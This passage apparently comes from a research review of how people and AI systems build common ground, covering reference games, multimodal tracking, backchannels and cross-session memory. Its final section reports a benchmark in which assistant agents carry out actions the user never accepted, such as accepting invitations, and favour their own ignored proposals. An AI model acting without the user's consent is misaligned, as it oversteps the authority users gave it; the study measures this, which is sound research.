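The model pairs would have ranked above the human pairs in a one-round test. Over four rounds, the human pairs came up with names such as "scary rodent" and needed fewer words. The model pairs used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round, and their word count did not fall in later rounds. Human matchers typically replied "got it", while GPT-5.2 as matcher tended to repeat the whole description, such as "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles".

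The model pairs reused at least 60 per cent of their words from one round to the next. Their descriptions stayed long, though, so the overlap mostly shows that the director kept writing the same kind of caption, not that the pairs had agreed on names.

The falling accuracy is harder to attribute to the lack of shared names. GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which is a tracking error. It also ran with reasoning switched off so that it would reply quickly. In follow-up games with reasoning switched on, model pairs scored between 92 and 100 per cent in the last round, though the researchers ran each setting only once or twice. The models were still verbose in these games.

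### High scores from copying

Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, looked more closely at how pairs reach their scores. In the PhotoBook game, each partner sees three photographs per round and must work out by talking which ones the other also has. The same photographs return in later rounds. Each of three models played 50 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first three rounds with games between people. Random guessing would score 9 out of 18 on average.

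| Pair | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 came close to the human score, but its conversations were very different. People exchanged many short turns, each giving the partner a chance to object or ask a question, while the models took a few long turns. The rate of new words also fell faster in people's conversations than in any model's, as one would expect if people were settling on names.

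Part of GPT-4.1's score came from copying guesses, not from understanding. In 56 of 150 rounds, the two players happened to have the same correct answers, so a player could be right by copying the other's correct guesses. GPT-4.1 scored 1.10 points higher, out of a possible 6, in these rounds than in the others, while people's scores differed by less than a tenth of a point. The models sometimes announced their guesses, and their partners adopted them. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, its gap between the two kinds of rounds shrank to 0.26 points.

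The final score did not show that the pair had built few shared names, and it counted guesses that one partner had copied from the other as agreement. A copied guess is a good example of false common ground, because the players agree on an answer without having established that they are looking at the same photograph.

### Listening to other people's names

A home robot may have to follow a conversation between two residents and then fetch what they were talking about. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models as overhearers. They used 80 conversations that two researchers had recorded with ten pairs of students in 2001 and never published, so the models could not have seen them in training. In each conversation, one student described ten pictures of baskets or dogs and the other picked them out. Each pair did four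 rounds with each set and made no mistakes. A model read the transcript and tried to pick the same ten pictures from 13.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average of any model in any round, at 76.5 per cent, and the best of the three open models reached 42.8 per cent. The models failed at the task itself, so the scores made the problem visible. The results show that the models had trouble following other people's names, but not whether they could have formed their own.

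In the 1989 experiment on overhearers, people who listened from the start improved from about 80 to 90 per cent over four rounds. Wang and colleagues found no consistent improvement in the models, but this slightly understates the gains of the strongest ones. When they started with the first round, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o gained between 1.9 and 3.5 points a round, compared with about 3 for the human overhearers. But the models' gains were less reliable when they started later, and the human figures come from different pictures.

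Several follow-up tests suggest that the models had trouble using the history. Telling GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B the correct answers after each round made no significant difference. Giving them the transcripts of all four rounds at once made them 7 to 26 points worse from the second round on. GPT-4o gained 16 points on the dogs when it received one description at a time, which suggests that recognising a single picture was not its main difficulty.

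### Do newer models form shared names?

Later studies tested stronger models, and pairs of them rarely failed at the task. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 with 42 human pairs in a tangram game. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds and the human pairs in nearly all, but the models used about 129 words a round and the people about 21.

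The study's main contribution is a test of whether the models' overlapping words come from their history together. The researchers created artificial partners by matching rounds from different pairs that were describing the same figure at a similar point in the game. People shared more words with their real partners than with the artificial ones, and the difference grew over the game. For GPT-5 there was no detectable difference. Its partners used the same words because they were the same model looking at the same figure, and their history together added no measurable overlap. When two copies of one model play this game, high overlap is therefore poor evidence of a conceptual pact, the kind of agreement on a name that Brennan and Clark described.

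Whether models shorten their descriptions depends heavily on their instructions. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), by Jones and colleagues, reported that pairs of GPT-5 improved until they were almost perfect, ahead of human pairs. That seemed to contradict the basket study. Members of both teams then worked together on *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), giving the basket task to pairs of GPT-5.2 and of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time. In half of the 40 games, they told the models to be informative but concise, and in the other half, to shorten their descriptions over the rounds and reuse their words.

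All the pairs were accurate. With the general instruction, GPT-5.5 still used 710 words a round, or about 59 per basket. With the explicit instruction, the total fell by 76 per cent. The names shrank from about five words per basket in the first round to fewer than three in the fifth ("bunny red eye"), and accuracy was 97.5 per cent. Unlike the first basket study, this one kept the pictures from earlier rounds in the model's input, which may be one reason accuracy no longer collapsed.

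The strongest model tested could produce short, stable names, but it did not infer on its own that a partner who already knew the basket needed less description. Zeng and colleagues caution that the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, such as reply format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference.

### Must models converge as people do?

The case for human-like names is weak when both partners are programs. If two models get every basket right, it may not matter that they use 59 words each time. Imai and colleagues note that people tire of producing extra words, while models can produce them with almost no effort. Long descriptions can even be safer. Under the explicit instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy slipped to 92.5 per cent in the last round, and a few games went wrong because a name like "dark round basket" fitted several baskets.

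The case for brevity is much stronger when one of the partners is a person, because reading takes time, even if the model produces the words without effort. At 240 words a minute, a 710-word round takes about three minutes to read, and the explicitly shortened version takes about 45 seconds. A model that ignores its partner's share of the work is not following the principle of least collaborative effort.

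In the first basket study, people paired with GPT-5.2 gave it average ratings below 3 out of 5 on the qualities that matter for working together, while human partners got between 4.25 and 4.88 for capability, helpfulness and adaptability. People directing GPT-5.2 wrote more words over more turns than people in any other kind of pair. Some people taking directions from it asked clarifying questions at first but then seem to have given up.

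Changing a description can also mislead. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, it introduced more and more new wording in later rounds, even for baskets the person had already placed correctly. A listener who knows a basket as "the scary rodent" and then hears a different description has good reason to think the speaker means another basket. Pairs in this condition lost accuracy fastest, although the ordering errors also contributed.

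Telling a model to be brief does not seem to be enough with human partners. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people and GPT-5 did poorly together even when the model was instructed to write short, human-like messages, though matchers in that study could not ask questions. A model that shortens its descriptions on instruction does so whether or not its partner has shown any sign of recognising the thing described, while a person waits for a sign such as "got it".

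Training may get closer to this. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a method, tested mainly on models based on the open Gemma 3 12B, that rewards a speaker when the listener finds the right picture and penalises long messages. According to Wang and colleagues, shared names emerged only when the training included both the reward and the penalty. With the penalty alone, a model would learn to be brief but not when a brief message is enough for the listener.

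## How can a system track common ground while people talk, point and act?

In the basket games, a matcher who typed "got it" told the director that it was time to move on. Across a table, a nod, a glance at the right object or a hand reaching for it may serve the same purpose. A system with a camera and a microphone can detect these signs, but it has to work out what each one is evidence of while the people keep talking.

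A nod suggests that the listener is following, but it doesn't show what they took the speaker to mean. Pointing at a box of screws shows which box the person means, if no other box is close by. A glance is weaker evidence than pointing, because people are always looking at something, whether or not they have it in mind. Carrying out a request is often the strongest sign of what the listener understood, because they have to choose a particular object and place.

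Early voice assistants had none of this evidence. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Situated Language Understanding*, note that when someone asked "What am I pointing at?", a phone could answer "Interesting question".

### Doing what was asked

*A Model of Information State in Situated Multimodal Dialogue* (Lai, Donatelli and colleagues, 2025) analyses recordings of pairs who built block structures over a video link. One person, the signaller, had a picture of the structure and told the other, the actor, how to build it. The researchers record the accepted facts, the open questions and a to-do list for each person. They also list the objects on the table and link each thing mentioned to one of them (symbol grounding).

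At one point, with a single block on the table, the signaller says "Take another block; put it next to it" and gestures at a spot. The actor puts a second block right beside the first. Her action shows how she understood him, and Lai and colleagues also treat it as a proposal that this is the block and the place he meant. Both remain open until he responds. He then asks her to spread the blocks apart a little, accepting the block but rejecting the place. If he had gone on to the next instruction, he would have accepted both.

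A system that has carried out a request still needs the other person's reaction before it can record that it understood correctly. The system also can't rely on people phrasing requests as commands. Excluding one-word remarks, the signallers used 191 statements and only 97 commands, because they often described how the finished structure should look.

The model assumes both people share a single public record, so it can't represent a signaller who looked away and never saw where the block went. To represent that, a system would need a separate record of what each person has noticed.

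### Open questions, evidence and agreed facts

Common ground tracking means working out, turn by turn, which task-relevant statements all participants now accept. *Common Ground Tracking in Multimodal Dialogue* (Khebour, Lai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the task using recordings of ten groups of three people. Each group had to use a balance scale to find the weights of five coloured blocks. They knew from the start that the red block weighed 10 grams. The blue block also weighed 10 grams, the green 20, the purple 30 and the yellow 50.

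The tracker keeps three lists: open questions, statements with some evidence behind them, and facts that the whole group accepts. Each block could weigh 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 grams, so the first list starts with 5 × 5 = 25 questions and the other two start empty. The tracker then handles each remark in four steps:

1. It turns the remark into numbers that represent the words, the tone of voice, any gestures, what people did with the blocks, whether the scale balanced, and what kind of teamwork the remark showed.
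2. A neural network uses these numbers, along with those for the three previous remarks, to label the remark as a statement, an acceptance or a doubt.
3. The tracker identifies what the remark was about, such as "red = blue".
4. Fixed rules update the three lists.

For each block, the rules keep a set of weights that are still possible. Stating that a block has a certain weight adds evidence for that weight. Any other statement adds evidence against the weights that don't fit it. An acceptance removes the weights that don't fit, and when only one is left, it becomes an agreed fact. The blue block's weight goes through these stages in one recorded exchange:

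| What happens | Label | Possible weights for blue | Status of "blue weighs 10 grams" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task begins | none | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | open question |
| One person weighs red against blue and says "looks like they're fairly equal" | statement: red = blue | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, with evidence against all but 10 | open question |
| Another says "yeah, I suppose" | acceptance of red = blue | 10 | agreed fact |

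The first person then says aloud that red and blue both weigh 10 grams, and the second replies "wait, let's see". Under the rules, the reply counts as a doubt about something the group has already agreed on. But in discussing the same exchange, Khebour and colleagues count the statement only as evidence, because nobody has accepted it yet.

The conflict arises because the rules add everything that follows logically from what the group has accepted, while people often take longer to notice what follows, or want to check it. A tracker could avoid attributing conclusions to people who haven't reached them by marking which facts the group accepted aloud and which the tracker inferred. An assistant could then check an inferred fact before relying on it, for example by asking "So blue must be 10 as well?"

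### Which signals helped

The network was weakest at recognising acceptance. It labelled moves as statements, acceptances or doubts with an F1 score of 0.61, weighted by how common each kind of move is. Labelling every move a statement would have scored about 0.60, because the study counted 195 statements, 61 acceptances and 15 doubts among its 271 labelled moves. The annotators also found the task difficult, with an agreement score of 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

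To compare the tracker's lists with the correct ones, Khebour and colleagues used the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of items that two lists share divided by the total number of items in both. If the tracker lists two facts, the correct list has three, and both of the tracker's are among them, the score is 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8. These are the averages over the ten groups:

| List | Words only | All signals |
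|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Evidence | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Agreed facts | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Evidence and facts combined | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The other signals helped only with agreed facts, and most of that gain came from two groups. In one of them, people said things like "ten and ten" while pointing at blocks and moving them. When the system used all the signals, the score for agreed facts rose in five groups, fell in four and stayed the same in one.

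The high combined scores are weak evidence of how well the network performed. For these results, the tracker looked up what each remark was about in the human annotations, so it could hardly miss the right statements and only had to put them in the right list. In eight of the ten groups, the combined score was exactly the same whether the network was given only tone of voice, only gestures, only actions or only the teamwork labels. The network was probably labelling nearly everything a statement, since such different signals would be unlikely to give identical results if it had learned much from them.

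The network labelled one person's "yeah they're together" as an acceptance when it was a new statement, and labelled an "okay" as a statement when it was an acceptance. Khebour and colleagues point out that such mistakes can turn one person's claims into group facts while leaving out what the others believe.

### Tracking a live conversation

In those tests, people had already transcribed the speech and labelled the gestures. In *TRACE*, VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) built a system that does everything itself while the group works. It transcribes speech, finds the blocks with a camera that also measures depth, and extends a line from a pointing finger to see which block it reaches. It estimates roughly where people are looking from the direction of their noses. It then rewrites vague remarks, so that "So, that's more than 20" becomes a remark about the purple block. The rules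 are much the same as before, but a new one moves an agreed fact back to the evidence list when someone doubts it.

TRACE processed five or six images a second on a gaming laptop, which its developers consider close to the minimum for live use. The table compares its average scores for four groups with those of the earlier method. The two middle columns show the scores when the researchers replaced one of its components with human annotations.

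| List | TRACE, live | With human transcripts | With human pointing labels | Earlier method, after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Evidence | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Agreed facts | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Evidence and facts combined | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

The comparison is unfair to TRACE because the earlier method handled only remarks that people had already marked as statements, acceptances or doubts. Still, TRACE scored zero on agreed facts in three of the four groups, so an assistant that relied on TRACE's list of facts would have had almost no correct information about what those groups had agreed.

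Correcting one component at a time didn't help much, because mistakes at different stages add up. In a demonstration, someone said "okay, I guess this one's 10", and TRACE correctly identified "this one" as the red block but labelled the remark as an acceptance. There was no earlier statement to accept, so the rules did not add the remark to the facts. Better speech recognition would not have prevented this error.

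### Turning gestures into words

Another approach is to describe the gestures and actions in words and leave the rest to a language model. Tu, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Paraphrasing for multimodal dialogue interpretation*, tried this on the same recordings. If one person said "That's ten so then" while another put the blue block on the scale, the model received both the remark and a short description of the action. It rewrote them as an ordinary sentence and later answered questions about which weights the group had agreed on. These are GPT-4o's average scores for agreed facts, out of 100:

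| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| The words alone | 28.6 |
| The words and five video images per remark | 34.5 |
| The words and written descriptions of gestures and actions | 45.8 |
| The words, with block names in place of "this" and "that" | 53.8 |
| Block names and written descriptions | 54.9 |

Written descriptions helped GPT-4o more than images did, but they were based on human annotations, so the comparison mainly shows how much GPT-4o missed in the images. The block names also came from people who had watched the video, which is probably why adding descriptions to the names made so little difference. The researchers questioned GPT-4o only at points where annotators had marked an acceptance, so it didn't have to recognise acceptance, the step that had given the other systems the most trouble. Newer models may get much more from video.

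Tu and colleagues also noticed that groups often carried on as if they had accepted a statement without anyone saying so. They relabelled the recordings, counting every statement as accepted unless a doubt followed. The number of acceptances rose from 45 to 146, and GPT-3.5's score with block names rose from 50.0 to 82.1. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the new labels changed the questions.

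The new rule may describe most of what happened in these groups, which all eventually found the right weights. But it makes the assumption that Clark and Schaefer criticised, and a system trained on these labels would learn to treat silence as agreement.

### When each person knows something different

Everyone in the weighing task can see the same scale. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by giving each person different information. Three directors each have a picture of one side of a Lego structure. A fourth person, the builder, has no picture but is the only one allowed to touch the blocks. A director who wants a red block moved may be right about their own side but unaware that the move would spoil another.

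The researchers annotated ten sessions. Nine groups took an average of seven minutes. The tenth spent almost 54 minutes and got the structure wrong.

Zhu and colleagues compared three kinds of language model with a set of rules that treat what people see, do and say as evidence of what they believe. Under these rules, a statement becomes common ground between two people once both accept it, and others join when they accept it too. Anyone who expresses doubt about the statement is removed from the group that shares it. Tracking who shares what is useful here because two directors can agree on something that the third has not understood.

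The models and the rules received only written annotations of speech, gestures and actions, not video. The table shows average Dice scores at the end of the nine successful sessions.

| Task | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen3 (4B) | GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the structure from the builder's actions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.16 | not tested |
| Work out the structure from all the annotations | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
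| List the group's shared beliefs, compared with the rules' list | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.36 | not applicable |

The models had trouble tracking the whole structure. Given only the builder's actions, the GPT-5 models averaged 0.38 on the state of the structure after each turn, but less than half that on the final structure. Speech and gestures seem to help with the final structure, but the two tasks also asked for answers in different formats, so the extra information may not account for the whole gain.

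When given all the annotations, the GPT-5 models did worse than models with only a few billion parameters and got nothing right for two groups. These results may have as much to do with the required format as with understanding. GPT-5 mini sometimes left out answers, so the researchers used GPT-5 in those cases.

The low scores for shared beliefs are hard to interpret because the models were scored against a list of beliefs that came from the rules, and where a model and the rules disagree, either could be wrong. When the researchers treated the listed beliefs as a description of the structure, that description matched what the groups had built with a score of only 0.37.

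In the session that failed, the group was so confused that the rules identified little or no common ground, and Qwen3 and the GPT-5 models matched the rules perfectly. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can detect when common ground is missing. That would be useful for an assistant that has to decide when to step in, but one failed group is little evidence, and a model that tends to list few shared beliefs would also get this case right.

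### A robot that sees a different table

In all these tasks, people could see the blocks in the same way, but a robot may not recognise things that are obvious to the person next to it. Chai, She and colleagues studied this problem in *Collaborative Effort towards Common Ground in Situated Human-Robot Dialogue* (2014). A person and a small robot faced a table with ten everyday objects, and the person had to teach the robot secret names for six of them. The researchers made the robot fail to recognise 10 or 30 per cent of the objects in some conversations, and 60 or 90 per cent in others.

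When the robot was confident that it had found the right object, it pointed and either said something like "Got it" or also described the object, as in "Sure, the orange bottle is Eric". The person could stop when they believed that the robot had learned all six names. The table's last column covers only the conversations where people believed this.

| Objects the robot missed | Robot's response | People who believed it had learned the names | Names it had actually learned, out of 6 |
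|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 30% | brief | 17 of 24 | 3.5 |
| 10 or 30% | with description | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |
| 60 or 90% | brief | 14 of 24 | 2.4 |
| 60 or 90% | with description | 6 of 24 | 3.7 |

When the robot gave brief responses, most people thought they had succeeded even though it had learned about half the names or fewer. This false common ground came from a reply that people normally use to show understanding. The robot's pointing didn't prevent it, because the table was crowded and the gesture could not always pick out one object.

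When the robot also described what it saw, far fewer people believed that they had finished. Some had presumably heard a mistake they would otherwise have missed. But the descriptions also let people refer back to things the robot had mentioned, which made the conversation harder for it to follow, so part of the difference may come from the robot's own errors. The gain in names learned was not quite statistically significant in these conversations, but it was clearer when a person corrected the robot's understanding of language behind the scenes. With these corrections, the robot learned 4.5 names with descriptions and 3.3 without when it failed to recognise most of the objects, but descriptions made little difference when it recognised most of them.

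Today's vision models recognise far more than this robot did, but they can still misread a scene without their partner knowing. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) addresses the same mismatch and makes the machine responsible for establishing and managing common ground with the person. For the bookcase assistant, this would mean saying "I can see five screws in the frame" instead of just "Okay", so the person can check at a glance.

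### Listening while talking

Listeners also give signs of understanding while the other person is still speaking. Linguists call a short response such as "mm-hm" a backchannel, because the listener is prompting the speaker to carry on and not taking over the turn. Full-duplex speech models, which can listen and speak at the same time, have to recognize the user's backchannels and produce their own.

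A system needs to interpret the user's feedback while it is speaking. If a user says "mm-hm" during a long explanation, the assistant should keep going, but if the user says "wait, which valve?", it should stop and answer. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) tests both cases. After an interruption, it checks how quickly the model stops talking and whether it deals with what the user said. After a backchannel such as "mm-hm", the model should continue. In an example from *DuplexSLA* (2026), a user says "that's right" during a long answer, and the model labels the remark as a backchannel and keeps speaking.

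An assistant should keep talking when a user says "mm-hm", but it should also treat this backchannel as evidence of what the user has understood, using its timing to tell which part. If a user says "mm-hm" after step two of a repair and is silent during step three, the assistant should record step two as acknowledged and step three as not yet acknowledged. A model that only learns to keep talking through backchannels would pass a test of interruptions without keeping this record.

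A system can also produce backchannels. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) added a small component that predicts from a speech model's internal states when an "uh-huh" should begin. When the predicted probability passes a threshold, the system makes the model produce one. The backchannels became more frequent and better timed, and human raters judged them on a par with real ones.

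This shows that the model's internal states contain information about when a person would respond, but not that the model has understood what was said. People can judge when to say "uh-huh" partly from pauses and intonation, and a model may do the same. Like the robot's "Got it", a well-timed "uh-huh" from such a model could mislead a user, perhaps more easily because it sounds so natural.

*DuplexAct* (2026) sets a stricter test of whether a model's backchannels, such as "mm-hm", fit what it says later. It covers backchannels that signal understanding or agreement and ones that signal confusion or doubt. The model has to give a suitable response of up to three words while the user is still talking, and its later speech has to fit that response unless something the user said in between justifies a change. For example, a model would fail if it said "mm-hm" when a user explained that deliveries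 now come on Thursdays, then suggested being at home on Wednesday for the parcel. It would also fail if it said nothing after the "mm-hm", because no later speech would support it.

This test can expose an empty "mm-hm", but passing it doesn't prove that the model understood at the time. The model can still access the user's words later, so it could say "mm-hm" on cue, work out the meaning afterwards and give a consistent answer. That delay would matter if the user acted in the meantime, for example by hanging up because they thought the message had got through.

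Timing also makes gestures harder to interpret. Tu and colleagues matched each gesture and action with the remark that overlapped with it most, which worked badly for one group that tended to handle the blocks and talk about them at different moments. A live system also has to interpret each remark without seeing what comes next. When TRACE processes the words "that one", the speaker's hand may still be on its way to the block.

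### Is an explicit record worth its cost?

Tracking with hand-written rules takes a lot of work because somebody has to list every statement that could become common ground, write the rules that connect these statements and label many recordings. Even the five blocks allow 5,005 statements, including comparisons between combinations of blocks, and the groups made only 128 of these statements. Any change to the task means doing much of this work again. Such a list is not practical for open-ended conversations.

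Language models can now write a record of common ground themselves. Mohapatra, Romary and colleagues (2026), in *Using Machine Mental Imagery for Representing Common Ground in Situated Dialogue*, tested this on conversations between two people who were moving through different rooms of a virtual building and describing them to each other. During each conversation, a vision-language model either wrote a summary of each room or had an image model draw a simple sketch of it, keeping the two speakers' rooms separate. In the sketches, a blue outline marked anything the model had assumed but nobody had confirmed. The system then answered 200 questions about what the speakers had said.

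| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The same model, reading the whole transcript | 18% |
| The same model, with written summaries made along the way | 40% |
| The same model, with sketches made along the way | 44% |
| A different model of similar size, reading the whole transcript | 38% |

Keeping a record more than doubled the first model's score. But the last row weakens the case for keeping one, because a model better at reasoning about text did almost as well without it. The records also lost information. One speaker hinted at the colour of a wall by asking "It's not yellow?", and the system skipped the remark because it didn't describe anything to draw. If models continue to improve at working from the whole conversation, the gain in accuracy from a separate record will probably shrink, and in simple tasks it may disappear.

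A short written record, such as "frame first: agreed; back panel last: suggested, no answer yet", also lets the user find a mistake before it causes trouble. If a model tracks everything internally, its partner may not know what it is treating as agreed or still open, even when it is right, and the robot experiment shows what happens when people have to guess. The record has to match what the model acts on, or it will give users false confidence.

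It can also be much smaller than Khebour and colleagues' lists, because it only has to cover the steps where a misunderstanding would cause serious problems.

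## Does common ground survive from one session to the next?

When the person and the assistant stop work on the bookcase for the night, nothing they agreed on carries over automatically. A language model starts each session with only the text that the surrounding system supplies. One evening's transcript is short enough to reload the next morning, but after months of daily use, the full history may be too long or too expensive to reload every time. Developers therefore add a memory system, a program that saves selected information and supplies some of it in later sessions.

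### Writing, retrieving and acting

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, divide the process into three steps. First, the system writes entries based on the conversation. Second, when a new request arrives, it retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Third, the model acts.

Suppose the assistant offers to reorder screws whenever a box runs low, and the person says "Fine, but only for this bookcase." A month later, the person finds a good local shop and tells the assistant to stop ordering. Besides the offer itself, the system has to keep four details:

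| Detail | In this case | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | the assistant made the offer | a suggestion looks like the person's own wish |
| Whether the other accepted it | the person said "Fine" | an ignored offer looks like an agreement |
| Where it applies | only to this bookcase | the assistant orders screws for the next project too |
| Whether it still holds | the person has cancelled it | the orders keep coming |

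Each step can lose any of these. A system that writes "User likes screws reordered automatically" leaves out the assistant's part in the arrangement and the limit on it. Retrieval usually matches words or meanings, so a search may bring back the offer without the reply, "Fine, but only for this bookcase", which mentions neither screws nor orders. Even with both in its input, the model may place the wrong order.

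### Which sofa?

Partners also need to recall the facts they have established, and people often identify these by how things were related, as in "the café next to the park where we had lunch". Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, tested whether models can follow such references. They wrote 400 questions, called IndiRef, about recorded conversations from two games. In one, two players move through different rooms of a virtual building and try to meet. In the other, two people compare nearly identical pictures over an audio link. A hundred questions rely on each of these clues:

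- order, such as the sofa in the second house I visited;
- position, such as the sofa in the room in front of the bathroom;
- a property, such as the sofa in the TV room;
- inference. If a player asks whether the partner's bathroom also has a pink towel, the player's own bathroom presumably has one.

The conversations mention several objects of the same type, so a model can't answer a question just by finding the word "sofa". It also has to answer as the other player, which means tracking whose house "my house" and "your house" refer to. People answered 87.5 per cent of the questions correctly. None of five open models got more than about a third right when given the whole conversation.

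Mohapatra and colleagues then withheld the transcript from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate a history too long to reload, and gave it a stored record instead. These are its average scores over the four kinds of question, with a second language model judging the answers:

| What the model worked from | Room game | Picture game |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| A summary | 24.3% | 17.5% |
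| Three passages found by matching words | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Three passages found by matching meaning | 14.5% | 3.0% |
| A structured record | 30.5% | 16.5% |

The retrieved passages, each seven utterances long, did badly, probably because no single passage shows which house came second. The structured record listed each object with its properties, its relations to other objects and the person who mentioned it, and included a log of events in order. In the room game, the record did almost as well as the whole conversation. In the picture game, the program that wrote the record often merged the two partners' pictures into one, so the record no longer showed who had said what.

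Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the model's score on the whole conversation by 18.5 points in both games. The training used about 600 questions about artificial conversations between two characters exploring a simulated world. But adding worked examples and advice on keeping the speakers apart to the model's instructions had already raised the score by 17 points, so training may have added very little beyond better instructions.

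Training the program that writes the record lowered its overall score from 23.5 to about 16 per cent when it had to keep the fixed format, and to about 4 per cent when it could choose its own. The program earned a reward only if a later step produced the right answer, so a poor record could earn one by luck and a good record could miss out because of a later mistake.

IndiRef is more useful for comparing kinds of record than for judging how well current systems remember. The models tested were small and mostly from 2024, and each question concerned a single conversation. A quarter of the questions test references by order, which made up only 9 of the about 400 references the researchers found in the original recordings.

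### Sketches and notes together

Mohapatra and colleagues had an image model sketch each room and used the 200 IndiRef questions about the room game. The score was 54.5 per cent when they kept both a sketch and a written summary of every room, compared with the 44 and 40 per cent reported above for either alone.

After each remark, their system decided whether the speaker had entered a new room, added something about the current one or said nothing worth recording. For each update, it generated three candidate images, checked them against the facts in the remark and kept the most accurate.

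Keeping a separate series of sketches for each player helped in a conversation about two basements. Player B asked whether A's basement had a white staircase, implying that B's did, and A described a brown one. The system that wrote summaries often took this as a correction and replaced B's white staircase with A's brown one, while the sketches kept the two staircases separate. The summaries were better at recording which rooms were next to each other. Both systems did worse on questions that required moving from one room to another, with about 30 to 35 per cent correct, compared with roughly 50 per cent for questions about a single room.

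The combined record is not clearly better than a trained model that reads the whole conversation. After its training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52 per cent on the room questions this way, though a different model judged its answers. The system with the combined record also sometimes found the right entry but failed to give a useful answer. When asked whether it remembered the colour of the walls in a player's first room, it retrieved the correct sketch and a note that the room was red, but replied "yes" without naming the colour.

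### A preference is not permission

A system could answer every question about sofas and still act without permission. In Chen and colleagues' main example, an assistant proposes that from now on it decline cold sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version of the conversation, the user agrees. In the other, the user moves on to something else, and the proposal is left pending, like the bookcase assistant's "back panel last". Weeks later, the same pitch arrives. If the user agreed, the assistant should decline it at once. Otherwise, it should ask.

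Even if a memory system has correctly recorded that the user hates sales pitches, this doesn't authorise the assistant to reject them. Chen and colleagues reviewed 34 benchmarks that test how models use earlier conversation and found none that checked whether an agent acts only on arrangements the user has accepted in an earlier session.

They built one from 160 scenarios, such as handling invitations, booking campsites and choosing audiobooks. Each scenario has five versions, which gives 800 tests. In one scenario, a friend from a painting class invites the user to her open house. The assistant accepts for the user and offers to do the same with every invitation when the calendar is free. Several months later, a colleague called Kevin invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The right response depends on what the user said in between:

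| The user's response to the offer | What the assistant should do about Kevin |
|---|---|
| agreed to make it the default | accept the invitation |
| asked how to get grass stains out of jeans | ask |
| agreed, but only for painting-class friends | ask |
| agreed, then later told the assistant to check first | ask |

In the fifth version, the assistant never makes the offer. The researchers scattered these exchanges through histories of 18 sessions covering two to five months. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in what the assistant should do could come only from the user's response.

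The first measure, sensitivity, is the share of pairs in which the agent both acts when the user accepted a proposal and asks when the user ignored it. An agent that always acts or always asks gets half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs. The second, contextual selectivity, uses proposals that the user accepted with a limit. The agent must act on a case inside the limit and ask about one outside it.

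### Good memory, poor judgement

The researchers tested four models, each with no memory, with the whole history, and with four memory systems. These are the results for sensitivity, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | No memory | Whole history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
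| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

No score was above 0.23. An agent that tossed a coin before each decision would get about a quarter of the pairs right, so these agents did no better than if they had ignored the user's answer. Scores for contextual selectivity were somewhat higher, but the best was 0.43.

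The memory systems did their intended job fairly well. With Qwen3.8-Flash, MemOS scored 0.75 on a standard test of whether a system keeps up with changes in what the user has told it, but the same combination scored 0.11 on sensitivity. The standard test measures whether a system gives the latest fact, which it can do without recording whether anyone agreed to anything.

Storing more in memory increased false common ground, which the study measures as the share of ignored proposals that the assistant carries out. Adding the text of the assistant's proposals to Qwen's Mem0 entries raised this share from 0.26 to 0.53, and it also rose in the seven other combinations tested this way. Adding a label that showed whether the user had accepted each proposal brought the figure for Qwen with Mem0 back down to 0.29, close to the original memory's figure but no better.

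Agents seem to be influenced by their own suggestions even without a memory system to distort them. When the whole history was available, agents were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to carry out an action they had proposed and the user had ignored than one they had never proposed.

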